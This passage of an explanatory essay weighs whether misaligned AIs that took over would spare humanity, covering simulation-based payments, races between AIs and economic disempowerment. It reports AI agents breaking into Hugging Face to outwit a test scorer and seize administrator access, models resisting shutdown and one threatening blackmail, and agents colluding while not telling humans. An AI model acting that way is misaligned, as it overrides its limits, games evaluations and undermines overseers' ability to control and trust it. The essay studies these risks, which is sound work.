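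An AI that takes over the real Earth doesn't know that its world is real. If successful civilisations run enough simulations, most AIs in its position are simulated. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation that rewards sparing them. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should therefore spare people if it thinks it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being in such a simulation.

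The AI has to commit itself early because the incentive fades. As it settled more of the universe, it would think it less and less likely that anyone was simulating such a large world, and eventually only the change to its code would protect people. This is a weak point in the proposal. Matolcsi admits that an AI would basically have to solve the alignment problem for itself to make the change reliable.

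The proposal is a form of acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other will do. The successful civilisation helps an AI in the hope that other AIs, which it will never meet, will help people. The simulations can influence an AI that doesn't understand acausal trade, as long as it wonders whether its world is real.

### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was replying to an earlier essay by Soares about decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Under some newer decision theories, agents should cooperate with others who can predict them, and some people hope that an AI using such a theory would share the universe with us. Soares argued that the AI would cooperate only if this got it more of what it wanted. He accepted that some copies of any agent may be in simulations, but saw no particular reason to expect the simulators to reward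 an AI for being nice to people.

Matolcsi answers that an AI would ask who was likely to simulate a planet about to develop superintelligence, and that the planet's own successful descendants are an obvious candidate. That seems reasonable, but other simulators might reward AIs for ruthless efficiency, which would give an AI a reason not to keep people. The AI would have to judge which kind of simulator was offering more.

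In later comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares made three more specific objections. One was that the civilisations that succeed would have to guess what to offer, because misaligned AIs will want different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks. The simulations largely solve this problem, since the simulators can inspect each AI to see what it wants.

Soares also doubted that the successful civilisations would make this trade. Every planet they gave to a simulated paperclip maximiser would be one they couldn't fill with happy people, and he guessed that one big universe is worth more than twice as much as two small ones. Matolcsi agrees that the trade is a bad deal for anyone who wants the greatest total happiness. But he expects that some people will care more about protecting families like their own, and that a small minority could provide the resources for the whole scheme.

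The third objection was that there may be hardly any successful civilisations. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches. Soares thinks that whether we survive is probably mostly settled by now, so even if we estimate a 20% chance of success, it doesn't follow that people succeed in 20% of the branches. He said that if success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the survivors could barely buy the losers a single star with everything they owned.

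His arithmetic is right. Seventy-five coin tosses all come up heads about once in 4 × 10²² attempts, and Ord's upper estimate for the number of stars within reach is 10²³. So the survivors could offer each losing branch at most about three stars on average.

Matolcsi doesn't think the odds are anywhere near that bad. He also argues that an AI should count every civilisation similar enough to ours to run the same simulations, including those whose histories diverged from ours 200 years ago, not just recently. This is a good answer if the AI is unsure where it is, because simulators from any of those histories could have created its world.

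### Whether the payments would be large enough

Ten planets wouldn't satisfy an AI that was in a hurry, because it would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, or billions of stars, by waiting a month. Matolcsi accepts this and says the simulators should work out how much each AI expects to lose and give it considerably more than that.

We can estimate whether they could afford to. Let p be the share of civilisations like ours that succeed, and f the share of their resources that they set aside for these payments. Let c be the share of its resources that a real AI gives up by sparing people. For an AI with a linear goal, sparing people is worthwhile on average if

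p × f > (1 − p) × c

The number of simulations doesn't appear in the calculation. If the successful civilisations run twice as many, an AI is more likely to be in one, but each reward has to be half as large.

Matolcsi thinks people would readily set aside one part in ten million. If sparing people delays the AI by a month, payments of that size work as long as more than about one civilisation in 6,000 succeeds. If it delays the AI by a year, about one in 500 would have to succeed. Matolcsi also considers that aliens might take territory the AI was too slow to reach, which could raise the loss from a year's delay to one part in 100 million. More than 9% of civilisations would then have to succeed, or the survivors would have to set aside more.

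So the scheme is feasible if AIs take it seriously, unless success is very rare. Matolcsi concedes that some AIs might not give up a real planet for simulators they have never seen. The scheme also wouldn't stop an AI from killing people to win, for the same reason that slight concern for people probably wouldn't.

AIs with bounded goals could be easier to influence. An AI that only wants to survive doesn't need planets, so the simulators can reward it with very few resources, and running more simulations strengthens their position. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. He would give it a 50% chance if it kept power but spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed them. If the AI is 90% sure that it is in a simulation, and would be safe in the real world whatever it did, its overall chances of survival for these three choices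 are 100%, 55% and at most 32.5%. It should therefore hand over power, in which case it would neither consume the Earth nor control it.

One possible way out for the AI is to conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let all of its copies survive. Most AIs in its position might then be in simulations it had created. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this.

### Living people or copies

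Whether outside payment would leave people free on the Earth depends on what the buyers asked for. Matolcsi gives his own prices:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alive and free on Earth | 10 planets |
| Also improves the Earth in ways that people accept | Up to 10 more |
| Permanently leaves some people alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs them as uploads | 2 planets, if the uploads are conscious in the way people are |

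He also reduces the reward in proportion to how many people the AI kills while taking over.

If uploads take almost no resources to make and sparing the Earth means giving up one planet, an AI does better by sparing the Earth when it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that it is in a simulation. But if sparing the Earth means giving up a million planets, it does better by making uploads unless it is more than 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation. The simulators could offset this by raising the reward for keeping people alive, but the AI would have to guess that they had done so.

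Most of the other selfish reasons protect people only for a time, or protect very few of them:

| Reason | What the AI would keep | How long the reason lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Workers and the people who support them, free or forced | Years to a few decades, until robots replace them |
| Trade | People whose work pays for their food | Until the AI can take their land at little risk, or food becomes too expensive |
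| Getting out of the way | People who move when it tells them to | Until it wants the land they moved to |
| Science | A sample of people, some perhaps free | Until it can simulate societies well enough |
| Sale to aliens | Probably an archive | Tens of millions of years or more |
| Payment by simulators | Free people on Earth, or uploads | Until it is sure its world is real, unless it has committed itself |

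An AI would have a lasting selfish reason to leave the Earth much as it is only if simulators or aliens insisted on a living planet. In the first years after a takeover, its need for human labour would make it more likely to control the Earth without consuming it, but by the time that need ended, it would have the robots it needed to convert the planet. If it then expected a buyer to want people only as copies, it could start converting the planet as soon as it had scanned them.

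## Several AI systems competing for the same resources

A single AI in control of the world could slow its factories for a month to keep people alive and lose almost nothing. If several AIs held power after a takeover, each might lose part of its share of the resources to the others if it slowed down. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs at war might need to grow quickly or seize what people have in order to win.

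Delaying everybody is very different from delaying one competitor. On Ord's figures, a whole civilisation that waits two days loses about a trillionth of cosmic resources. Now suppose that two AIs have equally large industries, which double every T days, and that one of them pauses for d days. The other's share of the total rises from one half to

1 / (1 + 2^(−d/T))

The table shows how many percentage points the AI that paused would lose:

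| Industry doubles every | Loss from a 2-day pause | Loss from a 1-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Month | 1.1 | 17 |
| Week | 4.9 | 45 |

Even if industry doubled only once a year, an AI that paused for two days while the others kept going would lose about a billion times as much as the whole civilisation would lose if everybody paused for those two days.

The true loss could be larger, since a small lead in factories might decide a war. Arriving first in space could also be an advantage. If both AIs sent equally fast probes to the same galaxies, the one that launched two days earlier would reach all of them two days earlier. But its rival might overtake it with a faster probe. Over a billion light-years, a probe faster by one part in 180 billion would make up the two days.

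### A race that neither side wants

Suppose that two AIs, A and B, are competing for resources worth 100 points, and that each values a living Earth at 1 point. That is 1% of the value of the resources, ten million times the billionth that would be enough for a single AI to spare people in earlier sections. An AI that expands at full speed while the other holds back takes 20 points from the other. If either expands at full speed, its waste heat and solar panels ruin the Earth, and neither gets the point for a living Earth.

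| | B spares the Earth | B expands at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares the Earth** | A gets 51, B gets 51 | A gets 30, B gets 70 |
| **A expands at full speed** | A gets 70, B gets 30 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

A does better by expanding whatever B does. It gets 70 instead of 51 if B spares the Earth, and 50 instead of 30 if B expands. The same is true for B, so both expand and get 50, although each would get 51 if both spared the Earth. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

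Greater concern for the Earth helps only if each AI also expects the other to hold back. If each valued a living Earth at 25 points, each would get 75 points if both spared it, and neither would gain by expanding alone. But an AI that expected its rival to expand would still expand, because holding back alone wouldn't save the Earth. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will.

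The dilemma is much weaker if industry grows slowly. If industry doubles every year, a month's pause loses an AI only 1.4 points, so two AIs that valued the Earth at 2 points and trusted each other could both accept the delay. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt likewise treats a race as enough to override an AI's slight concern for people only if keeping them alive would lose the AI a substantial fraction of its resources.

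A race between AI systems also threatens the planet more than it threatens people. Once industry gave off enough heat to warm the Earth by 4 degrees, sheltering eight billion people at a kilowatt each would take less than a thousandth of its power. An AI that cared a little about people might keep them in shelters without slowing down.

Soares replied to Christiano that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race might end before it did much to the Earth. Industry that doubles every year takes about ten years to reach those 4 degrees, so an AI that won within a year would be left with a mostly intact planet, apart from any war damage. It could then take its time deciding what to do with the planet. But if industry doubled every week or two, a year would be plenty of time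 to ruin it.

An AI that didn't want to expand might share the world with one that did. Greenblatt points out that rapid expansion would then happen unless the AIs agreed on limits or some of them fought to stop it. If five AIs each had an independent 30% chance of wanting to use the whole planet, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of them did. Similar training would make the AIs' goals less independent, but having several AIs still tends to make it more likely that the planet gets used up, unless they can restrain one another.

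### Agreements between AIs

Two AIs capable of running the world would presumably notice that they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and they might be able to escape it in ways that people can't. Each could let the other inspect its code, or they could jointly build a successor programmed to carry out their agreement and hand their power over to it. Inspections would help with disagreement about who would win a war and distrust of promises, the two problems that tend to spoil bargains between people and AIs. The inspections would have to be very thorough, because an AI with a hidden factory in the asteroid belt could break the agreement and gain a lead before anyone noticed.

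If the AIs made a binding agreement to wait, slight concern for people would be effective again, because an AI that cared could compensate the others for their tiny losses. Only one AI would have to care. If each of three AIs had an independent 50% chance of caring enough to do this, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one did. So people might be safer under several AIs than under one if the AIs could make binding agreements, and in more danger if they couldn't.

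An agreement between AI systems to divide resources would protect people only if some party to it wanted to protect them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a story in which three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. When one pulls ahead, they avoid a conflict by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, one for each organisation and none for people. Each organisation then fortifies its own sector.

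Rival human powers have made agreements that excluded the people affected. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. The rules reduced the risk of war between the Europeans but did not protect Africans from them. AIs dividing up resources would have even less reason to include people in negotiations if people could neither threaten them nor supply anything they needed.

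People would have a better chance of being included if they set up the rules while AIs still needed people. *AI rights for human safety* proposes giving AIs the legal right to own property and make contracts, so that AIs and people would have more to gain from trade than from war. A reader asked whether sufficiently capable AIs would soon own all the property, and they might, even if they kept every contract.

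### Losing income without losing a war

Kulveit and colleagues start from how people get their share of what the economy produces. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide your coffee because you can pay for it, and you get that money mostly by working. If AIs did the work more cheaply, coffee might still be on sale, but fewer people could afford it.

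Companies could bring this about without bad intentions. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but so far not for software. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills they expected AIs to take over, which would make people less useful even before AIs could do the work.

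Economists disagree about whether wages have to collapse. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat work as a set of tasks of varying complexity and ask whether machines automate them faster than the economy accumulates capital. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the same work, describe a path in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. People would have little warning, because their pay would rise until shortly before the collapse.

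*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) adds land and energy to the problem. Korinek treats people and machines alike, as things that supply labour and use up resources to maintain and multiply themselves. In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)

where T is the fixed supply of land and energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are how much work each person and each machine does. In a competitive market, the owners of T receive a fraction α of output, and the rest goes to labour.

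Suppose a machine does the work of ten people and so earns ten times a person's wage. If anyone can build more machines, their numbers will grow until each one earns only enough to maintain itself. A person will then earn a tenth of the cost of maintaining a machine. If that doesn't buy enough food, people can't live on their wages, however rich the economy is. In this model, machines can produce entirely for other machines, which answers the usual objection that companies need human customers.

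Korinek concludes that as machines improve, wages and the human population both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. People could keep all the income from land and energy, leaving machines only what they need to keep running. AIs could have no use for the scarce resources that go into human goods. Or AIs could depend on something that only human labour can make. Enough good robots would probably end the need for human labour, and AIs would certainly use land and energy, so people's survival in this model depends on what they own.

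### What a field is worth

At an average of 200 watts per square metre, each person's 2,000 square metres of cropland receives 400 kW of sunlight. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would turn that into 80 kW of electricity, or about 700,000 kWh a year. The prices in this table are rough assumptions:

| Use of 2,000 square metres | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| One person's food, at $3 a day | $1,100 |
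| Electricity, at 5 cents per kWh | $35,000 |
| Computing, with 80 one-kilowatt chips rented out at $2 an hour | $1.4 million |

Most of the computing revenue would pay for chips, buildings and panels. But even if these cost 95% of it, the remaining $70,000 would be more than 60 times the value of the food, and farmers have expenses too. The land would be worth more as a farm only if these costs exceeded 99.9% of the computing revenue.

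Datacentres haven't bought up the world's farmland because they don't yet need that much power and cheaper land is available. The Sahara, at about 9 million square kilometres, would supply 36 times the power humanity generated in 2000 if it were covered with the same panels. Power generation could therefore double about five times from its 2000 level before industry needed farmland, but only four more doublings would require all the land on Earth. The rental price of computing would probably fall as supply grew, which would also protect farms, but in an economy run largely by and for AIs, demand for computing might grow as fast as supply.

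People who lost the farmland wouldn't necessarily starve. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and crops on 2,000 square metres turn only a tiny fraction of the sunlight into food. If factories could make food from electricity at 10% efficiency, one person would need about a kilowatt, or 25 square metres of panels. They would still have to outbid anyone who wanted that kilowatt to run a chip. Someone who had kept even a small field could easily afford it, but a person with no savings or useful skills couldn't.

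### Whether property, taxes or votes would hold

Anyone who owned 2,000 square metres of land could collect $70,000 a year in rent and buy all the food they wanted, at least until food became far more expensive. People who owned nothing would be in trouble, and owners could join them by selling. If an AI could earn more from the land than any person could, it would offer a tempting price, and the seller's grandchildren might have nothing left. A law against selling land to AIs would prevent this if somebody enforced it.

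Starting out wealthy may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who had a strong position at the beginning of the industrial revolution and lost it to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly didn't starve, so the example is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose their lives. But they lived under a state that still needed human soldiers and officials and continued to protect their property.

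A very small tax could support everyone. If solar panels covered all the land on Earth, a tax of a sixth of 1% of their output would provide as much power as humanity generated in 2000. Competition wouldn't rule out such a tax. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one reinvests everything while the other gives 1% of its income to its people and reinvests the rest. By the time the first economy has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown 933-fold and still has 48% of their combined total.

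*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests going further and allocating resources by need, through universal public services, instead of by ability to pay. The difficult part is getting a government to keep doing this. Kulveit and colleagues compare future governments with those of countries that live on oil revenue. Oil-funded governments don't depend on taxing their citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. Many still spend generously on ordinary people, partly to avoid unrest. A government with automated police and soldiers would have less reason to fear unrest, and its soldiers would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. It would also depend less on its citizens than they would on its payments.

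Countries that tried to protect people by keeping AIs out of important decisions might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies would be those where people had lost the most influence, and they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The risk of falling behind is greater with restrictions that slow growth substantially than with a 1% tax. A few large countries could also agree on common rules, as they have on nuclear weapons, if they saw the danger in time. But Hadfield and Koh (2025) say economists have yet to work out which institutions markets full of AI agents would need, so countries would have no tested design to adopt.

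Feeding people would use far less of an economy's resources than keeping the planet as it is. A country that left half its land free of solar panels and factories would have half as much room to grow, a far greater loss than a small tax would cause. If competition pushed governments towards the least expensive way of looking after their citizens, they would feed people from factories, house them in towers, and build on the countryside. This might destroy the natural environment, even if people could live quite comfortably without it.

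### From cheap goods to a converted planet

Critch's "production web" scenario shows how the process could go further without any single AI planning it. Companies adopt software that manages their staff better than human managers do, and those without it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages. Goods become extremely cheap, so hardly anyone objects, and nobody has grounds to sue under antitrust law, which is based on harm to consumers.

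In one version of the story, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the others have to follow. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing something other than human welfare, shutting the companies down would require a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out, because machines don't need them.

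Critch also describes a much faster version, in which a factory takes six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. With the energy budget used earlier for solar-powered industry, such a factory could weigh only about 7 grams per square metre of solar panel, less than a tenth of the weight of the same area of office paper. Mines, steelworks or anything like them couldn't grow that fast on sunlight. The slower version doesn't depend on such speed, since a few decades of ordinary growth could do the same damage.

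Property rights would be little help against that damage, because nobody owns the climate. Suppose that 10,000 companies each give off 10¹² watts of heat, together warming the planet by 4 degrees. A company that shut down would lose its whole business but cool the Earth by only 0.0004 degrees. A farmer who refused every offer for her land would still lose her harvest to the heat from her neighbours' land.

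A reviewer of Critch's post objected that he assumes an economy in which somebody always makes the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against them. A simpler objection is that the companies' owners need to breathe, so AIs that did what the owners wanted would warn them years in advance and stop when told to. Critch answers that competition can lead everyone into an outcome that nobody wants, as in the prisoner's dilemma. That is believable in the early stages, when each concession is small and the goods are cheap, but less so when the owners and their government leaders are about to die, because the handful of countries that control most of the world's industry would have strong reason to agree on a limit.

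Conversion by this route therefore seems to require that people lose the ability to stop the machines before people badly want to. That could happen if AIs came to own the companies, run the police, and ignore or mislead the people they nominally worked for. The AIs would then hold effectively all the power without anyone having seized it, which would count as a takeover under a broad definition. Greenblatt's narrower definition excludes power that AIs gain through deals they largely keep, so under it the outcome would often count as conversion without a takeover.

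## What present AI systems show about these motives

Nobody has built an AI that could take over the world, so evidence about what such an AI would want has to come from much weaker systems, through experiments and one serious accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had meant them to have this access, and they wrote down much of their reasoning as they went.

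### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. According to its technical report, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release carried out the intrusion, and the research model did most of it.

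Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were a small minority. But of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

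METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. According to METR, the agents had found a way to work out any task's flag without attacking the program within hours of setting up the message board. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for not using the intended flaw.

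METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
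| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. The researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's own report still describes the agents as looking for solutions, but under either description they were trying to pass a test.

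The scorer the agents were worried about didn't exist. OpenAI wasn't checking how agents obtained their flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they had worked out.

### Access for a task and access in general

Two-thirds of the agents in the table were also interested more broadly in infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for many tasks. Some reasoned that general capabilities would help their peers. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this combination of a narrow goal and a wide search for resources. It isn't very reassuring that the agents only wanted to pass a test, because the AI in the story about pi doesn't want resources for their own sake either.

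More reassuringly, the agents seem to have lost interest in access once it stopped being useful. One of the main coordinators on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the programs it had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it apparently gave up on the attack. METR isn't certain of this, because the agent's record ends shortly afterwards. Many other agents stopped running at about the same time, probably because something outside their control shut them down. On the last day METR studied, the remaining agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR doesn't know what, if anything, they did with those rights. The evidence suggests that the agents gathered access for a purpose rather than hoarding it, but it isn't decisive.

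The research model probably learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI describes one agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, using a website that offered no way to set one. The agent explored its computer, gave itself full administrative control and changed the time directly. It received a reward for this. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during part of a training run that contributed to the research model.

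The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more similar incidents across all the major AI companies. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) rates incidents partly by "overreach", which includes acquiring or using resources that an agent wasn't meant to. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects many other cases, such as agents in a simulated world that used a fault in its physics to surf on boxes. It concludes that a capable optimiser will treat its guardrails as another part of the environment. But people collect such anecdotes because they are surprising, so they are better evidence that such behaviour can happen than of how often it does.

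Reinforcement learning doesn't always push models in this direction. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at successive stages of its training. Each version was given the same 76 tasks, and another AI judged whether its answers showed reasoning in favour of actions such as evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people.

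The model gave such answers to 25.0% of the tasks after learning to imitate examples, and to 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. The next stage was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check. The rate rose to 46.1% early in this stage but fell to 11.8% by the end. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, so the size of the rise is uncertain. They agreed on 88% at the end, which makes the low final figure more believable.

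Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model can write such an answer without having the corresponding goal. Their model also only wrote about situations, while OpenAI's agents acted in a real computer system where exceeding their limits sometimes earned a reward. The two results may differ more because of what the training rewarded than because of reinforcement learning itself.

Rewarding an AI for small cheats could lead to wider misbehavior. A survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to cheat in harmless ways, such as gaming the scores for poems. The resulting models could then express a desire for dictatorship or evade shutdown. If that happened in a much more capable system, a developer who had rewarded it only for fooling a scorer might get an AI that wanted power more generally.

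### Whether they know when to stop

The most direct test for runaway maximisation would be to give an AI a factory, ask it for 32 paperclips, and watch what it did after making them. The ExploitGym agents never believed they had finished their task, because they didn't think their flags would count, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do once they believed they had.

Many of the agents had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they could work, the more likely they were to start probing their surroundings. So they looked for extra access mostly when they were failing, unlike an AI that keeps going after it has succeeded.

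But they also behaved a little like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps checking its count. They had flags that would have passed, but they doubted this and so spent days gaining access to other people's computers.

At least one agent decided it was certain enough and, minutes before submitting, cancelled an experiment it had planned to learn more about the scorer. It was already over 90% confident in the flag it could work out, and it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%. An AI with a bounded goal might reason the same way about converting a planet.

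Agents didn't always try to keep themselves running. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, usually because they thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did. The results could still help other agents. They seem to have valued survival mainly as a way to finish the task.

Experiments on shutdown suggest the same thing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Three of the most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered more problems 88% to 95% of the time.

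An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to shut down. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model that wanted to survive would presumably have resisted harder, so these models were probably just trying to finish their maths problems.

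### What models give up for people

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would accept worse results to avoid hurting anyone. It put each model in charge of something like a farm or a bank and gave it two options. One option achieved the model's goal but harmed some people, for example by causing minor injuries, while the other was harmless but less effective. The test has 1,428 scenarios like this and another 1,012 in which the effective option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

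The second set helps to separate concern for people from a general dislike of damage. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, and the one on objects includes a few cases in which a model made no clear choice:

| Model | Avoided harming people | Avoided damaging objects | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 2% | 5 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 3% | 18 |
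| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% | 41 |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort) | 89% | 59% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% | 9 |

Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones. None of the tested models was completely indifferent to people, and all of them were more careful when the harmful option affected 15% of people instead of 5%. Avoiding the harm meant giving up a benefit of 10% or 50%, far more than the billionth that might be enough to save humanity after a takeover. The size of the benefit made little difference to the choices of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

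Claude Sonnet 4 appears the most protective of people, but it was almost as protective of furniture. It avoided nearly all harm to people, so the gap between the two could not have been much larger, and the test can't show how much it cared about people in particular. A general reluctance to damage things might protect the Earth better than concern for people would, since an AI could satisfy that concern by putting people in shelters. But this reluctance makes a model less useful, so Simhi and colleagues count it as a fault, and developers have a reason to train it away.

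Even an AI with a good score could easily do harm over a long project. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the harmless option about 4% of the time. An AI that hurt people at that rate, independently each time, would have only about a 12% chance of making 50 such decisions without hurting anyone.

The models generally identified which option was harmful, and their judgments matched those of human volunteers, but they gave the goal priority. This supports Bostrom's point that an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it. Adding a sentence that stressed the goal's importance lowered some models' scores for avoiding harm by ten percentage points or more.

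The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had scruples but rarely acted on them. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most went ahead anyway. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher from a hacked account, and that agent complied. In about 1,300 records, METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none that did so.

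The AIs were much more considerate towards one another. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. Similar AIs might therefore find it easier to cooperate after a takeover than a prisoner's dilemma suggests.

There is less evidence about whether models care about the natural world. *Bioalignment* (2026) uses 50 prompts to measure how favourably models regard biological solutions to problems, and finds that training on a few million tokens (word fragments) of text can change a small model's attitude. The paper cautions that it is unknown whether these answers predict what a model would do. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) argues that even a model that usually makes ecologically sound choices might destroy living systems if it had to meet a quota or feared decommissioning. It also doubts that teaching models that biology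 is useful would make them good stewards. That seems right, because an AI that valued a rainforest only for its chemistry would have no use for the forest once it had recorded that chemistry.

### From passing a test to holding power

Instructions greatly change how these systems behave. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models broke into out-of-bounds systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. But nobody could be sure that an AI that had taken over would still follow its developer's instructions.

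Whether a model can tell that it is being tested also matters. The ExploitGym agents recognized that they were in a test and behaved worse, because they were trying to satisfy an examiner they had imagined. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it is being tested. The agents often planned how to get past automated checks but very rarely discussed hiding anything from humans, although METR says it could have missed cases. In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. The situation was so neatly arranged that the model might have been acting out the story.

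Thorstad doesn't think evidence like this gives much reason to expect AIs to resist shutdown when resisting would cause a catastrophe. In Schlatter's experiment, the models harmed nobody, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed it. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. He was writing in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls that attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. A reader replied that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete a task. Both could be right, because a much more capable AI that tried that hard would be dangerous whatever its task.

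None of these systems has had more power than it could use. The agents worked for days at most, on tasks they were mostly failing, against people who could shut them down. We haven't seen what such an agent would do with a planet's resources after achieving all its goals. METR also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

If a future AI had the same motive and overwhelming power, it would probably start by taking over whatever judged its work. An ExploitGym task has only two results, pass and fail, so once the AI had secured a pass, it would have little use for the planet unless it wanted to guard that result forever, like the AI with the statue. But developers also train AIs on goals such as profit or speed, which have no maximum score. An AI that took over to raise such a score might always have a use for more computers, unless it gave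 itself the largest number it could write down.

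## Probabilities that have been given

Researchers have published many probabilities that AI will kill or overpower humanity, ranging from less than 0.01% to 99.9%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. Hardly anyone has estimated the probability that an AI would consume the Earth.

### Greenblatt's calculation

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and estimates how many people die. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, but he gives a number for nearly every step.

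He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%. This includes AIs that care about people and AIs that expect somebody else to compensate them. He thinks there is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68, or about 70%.

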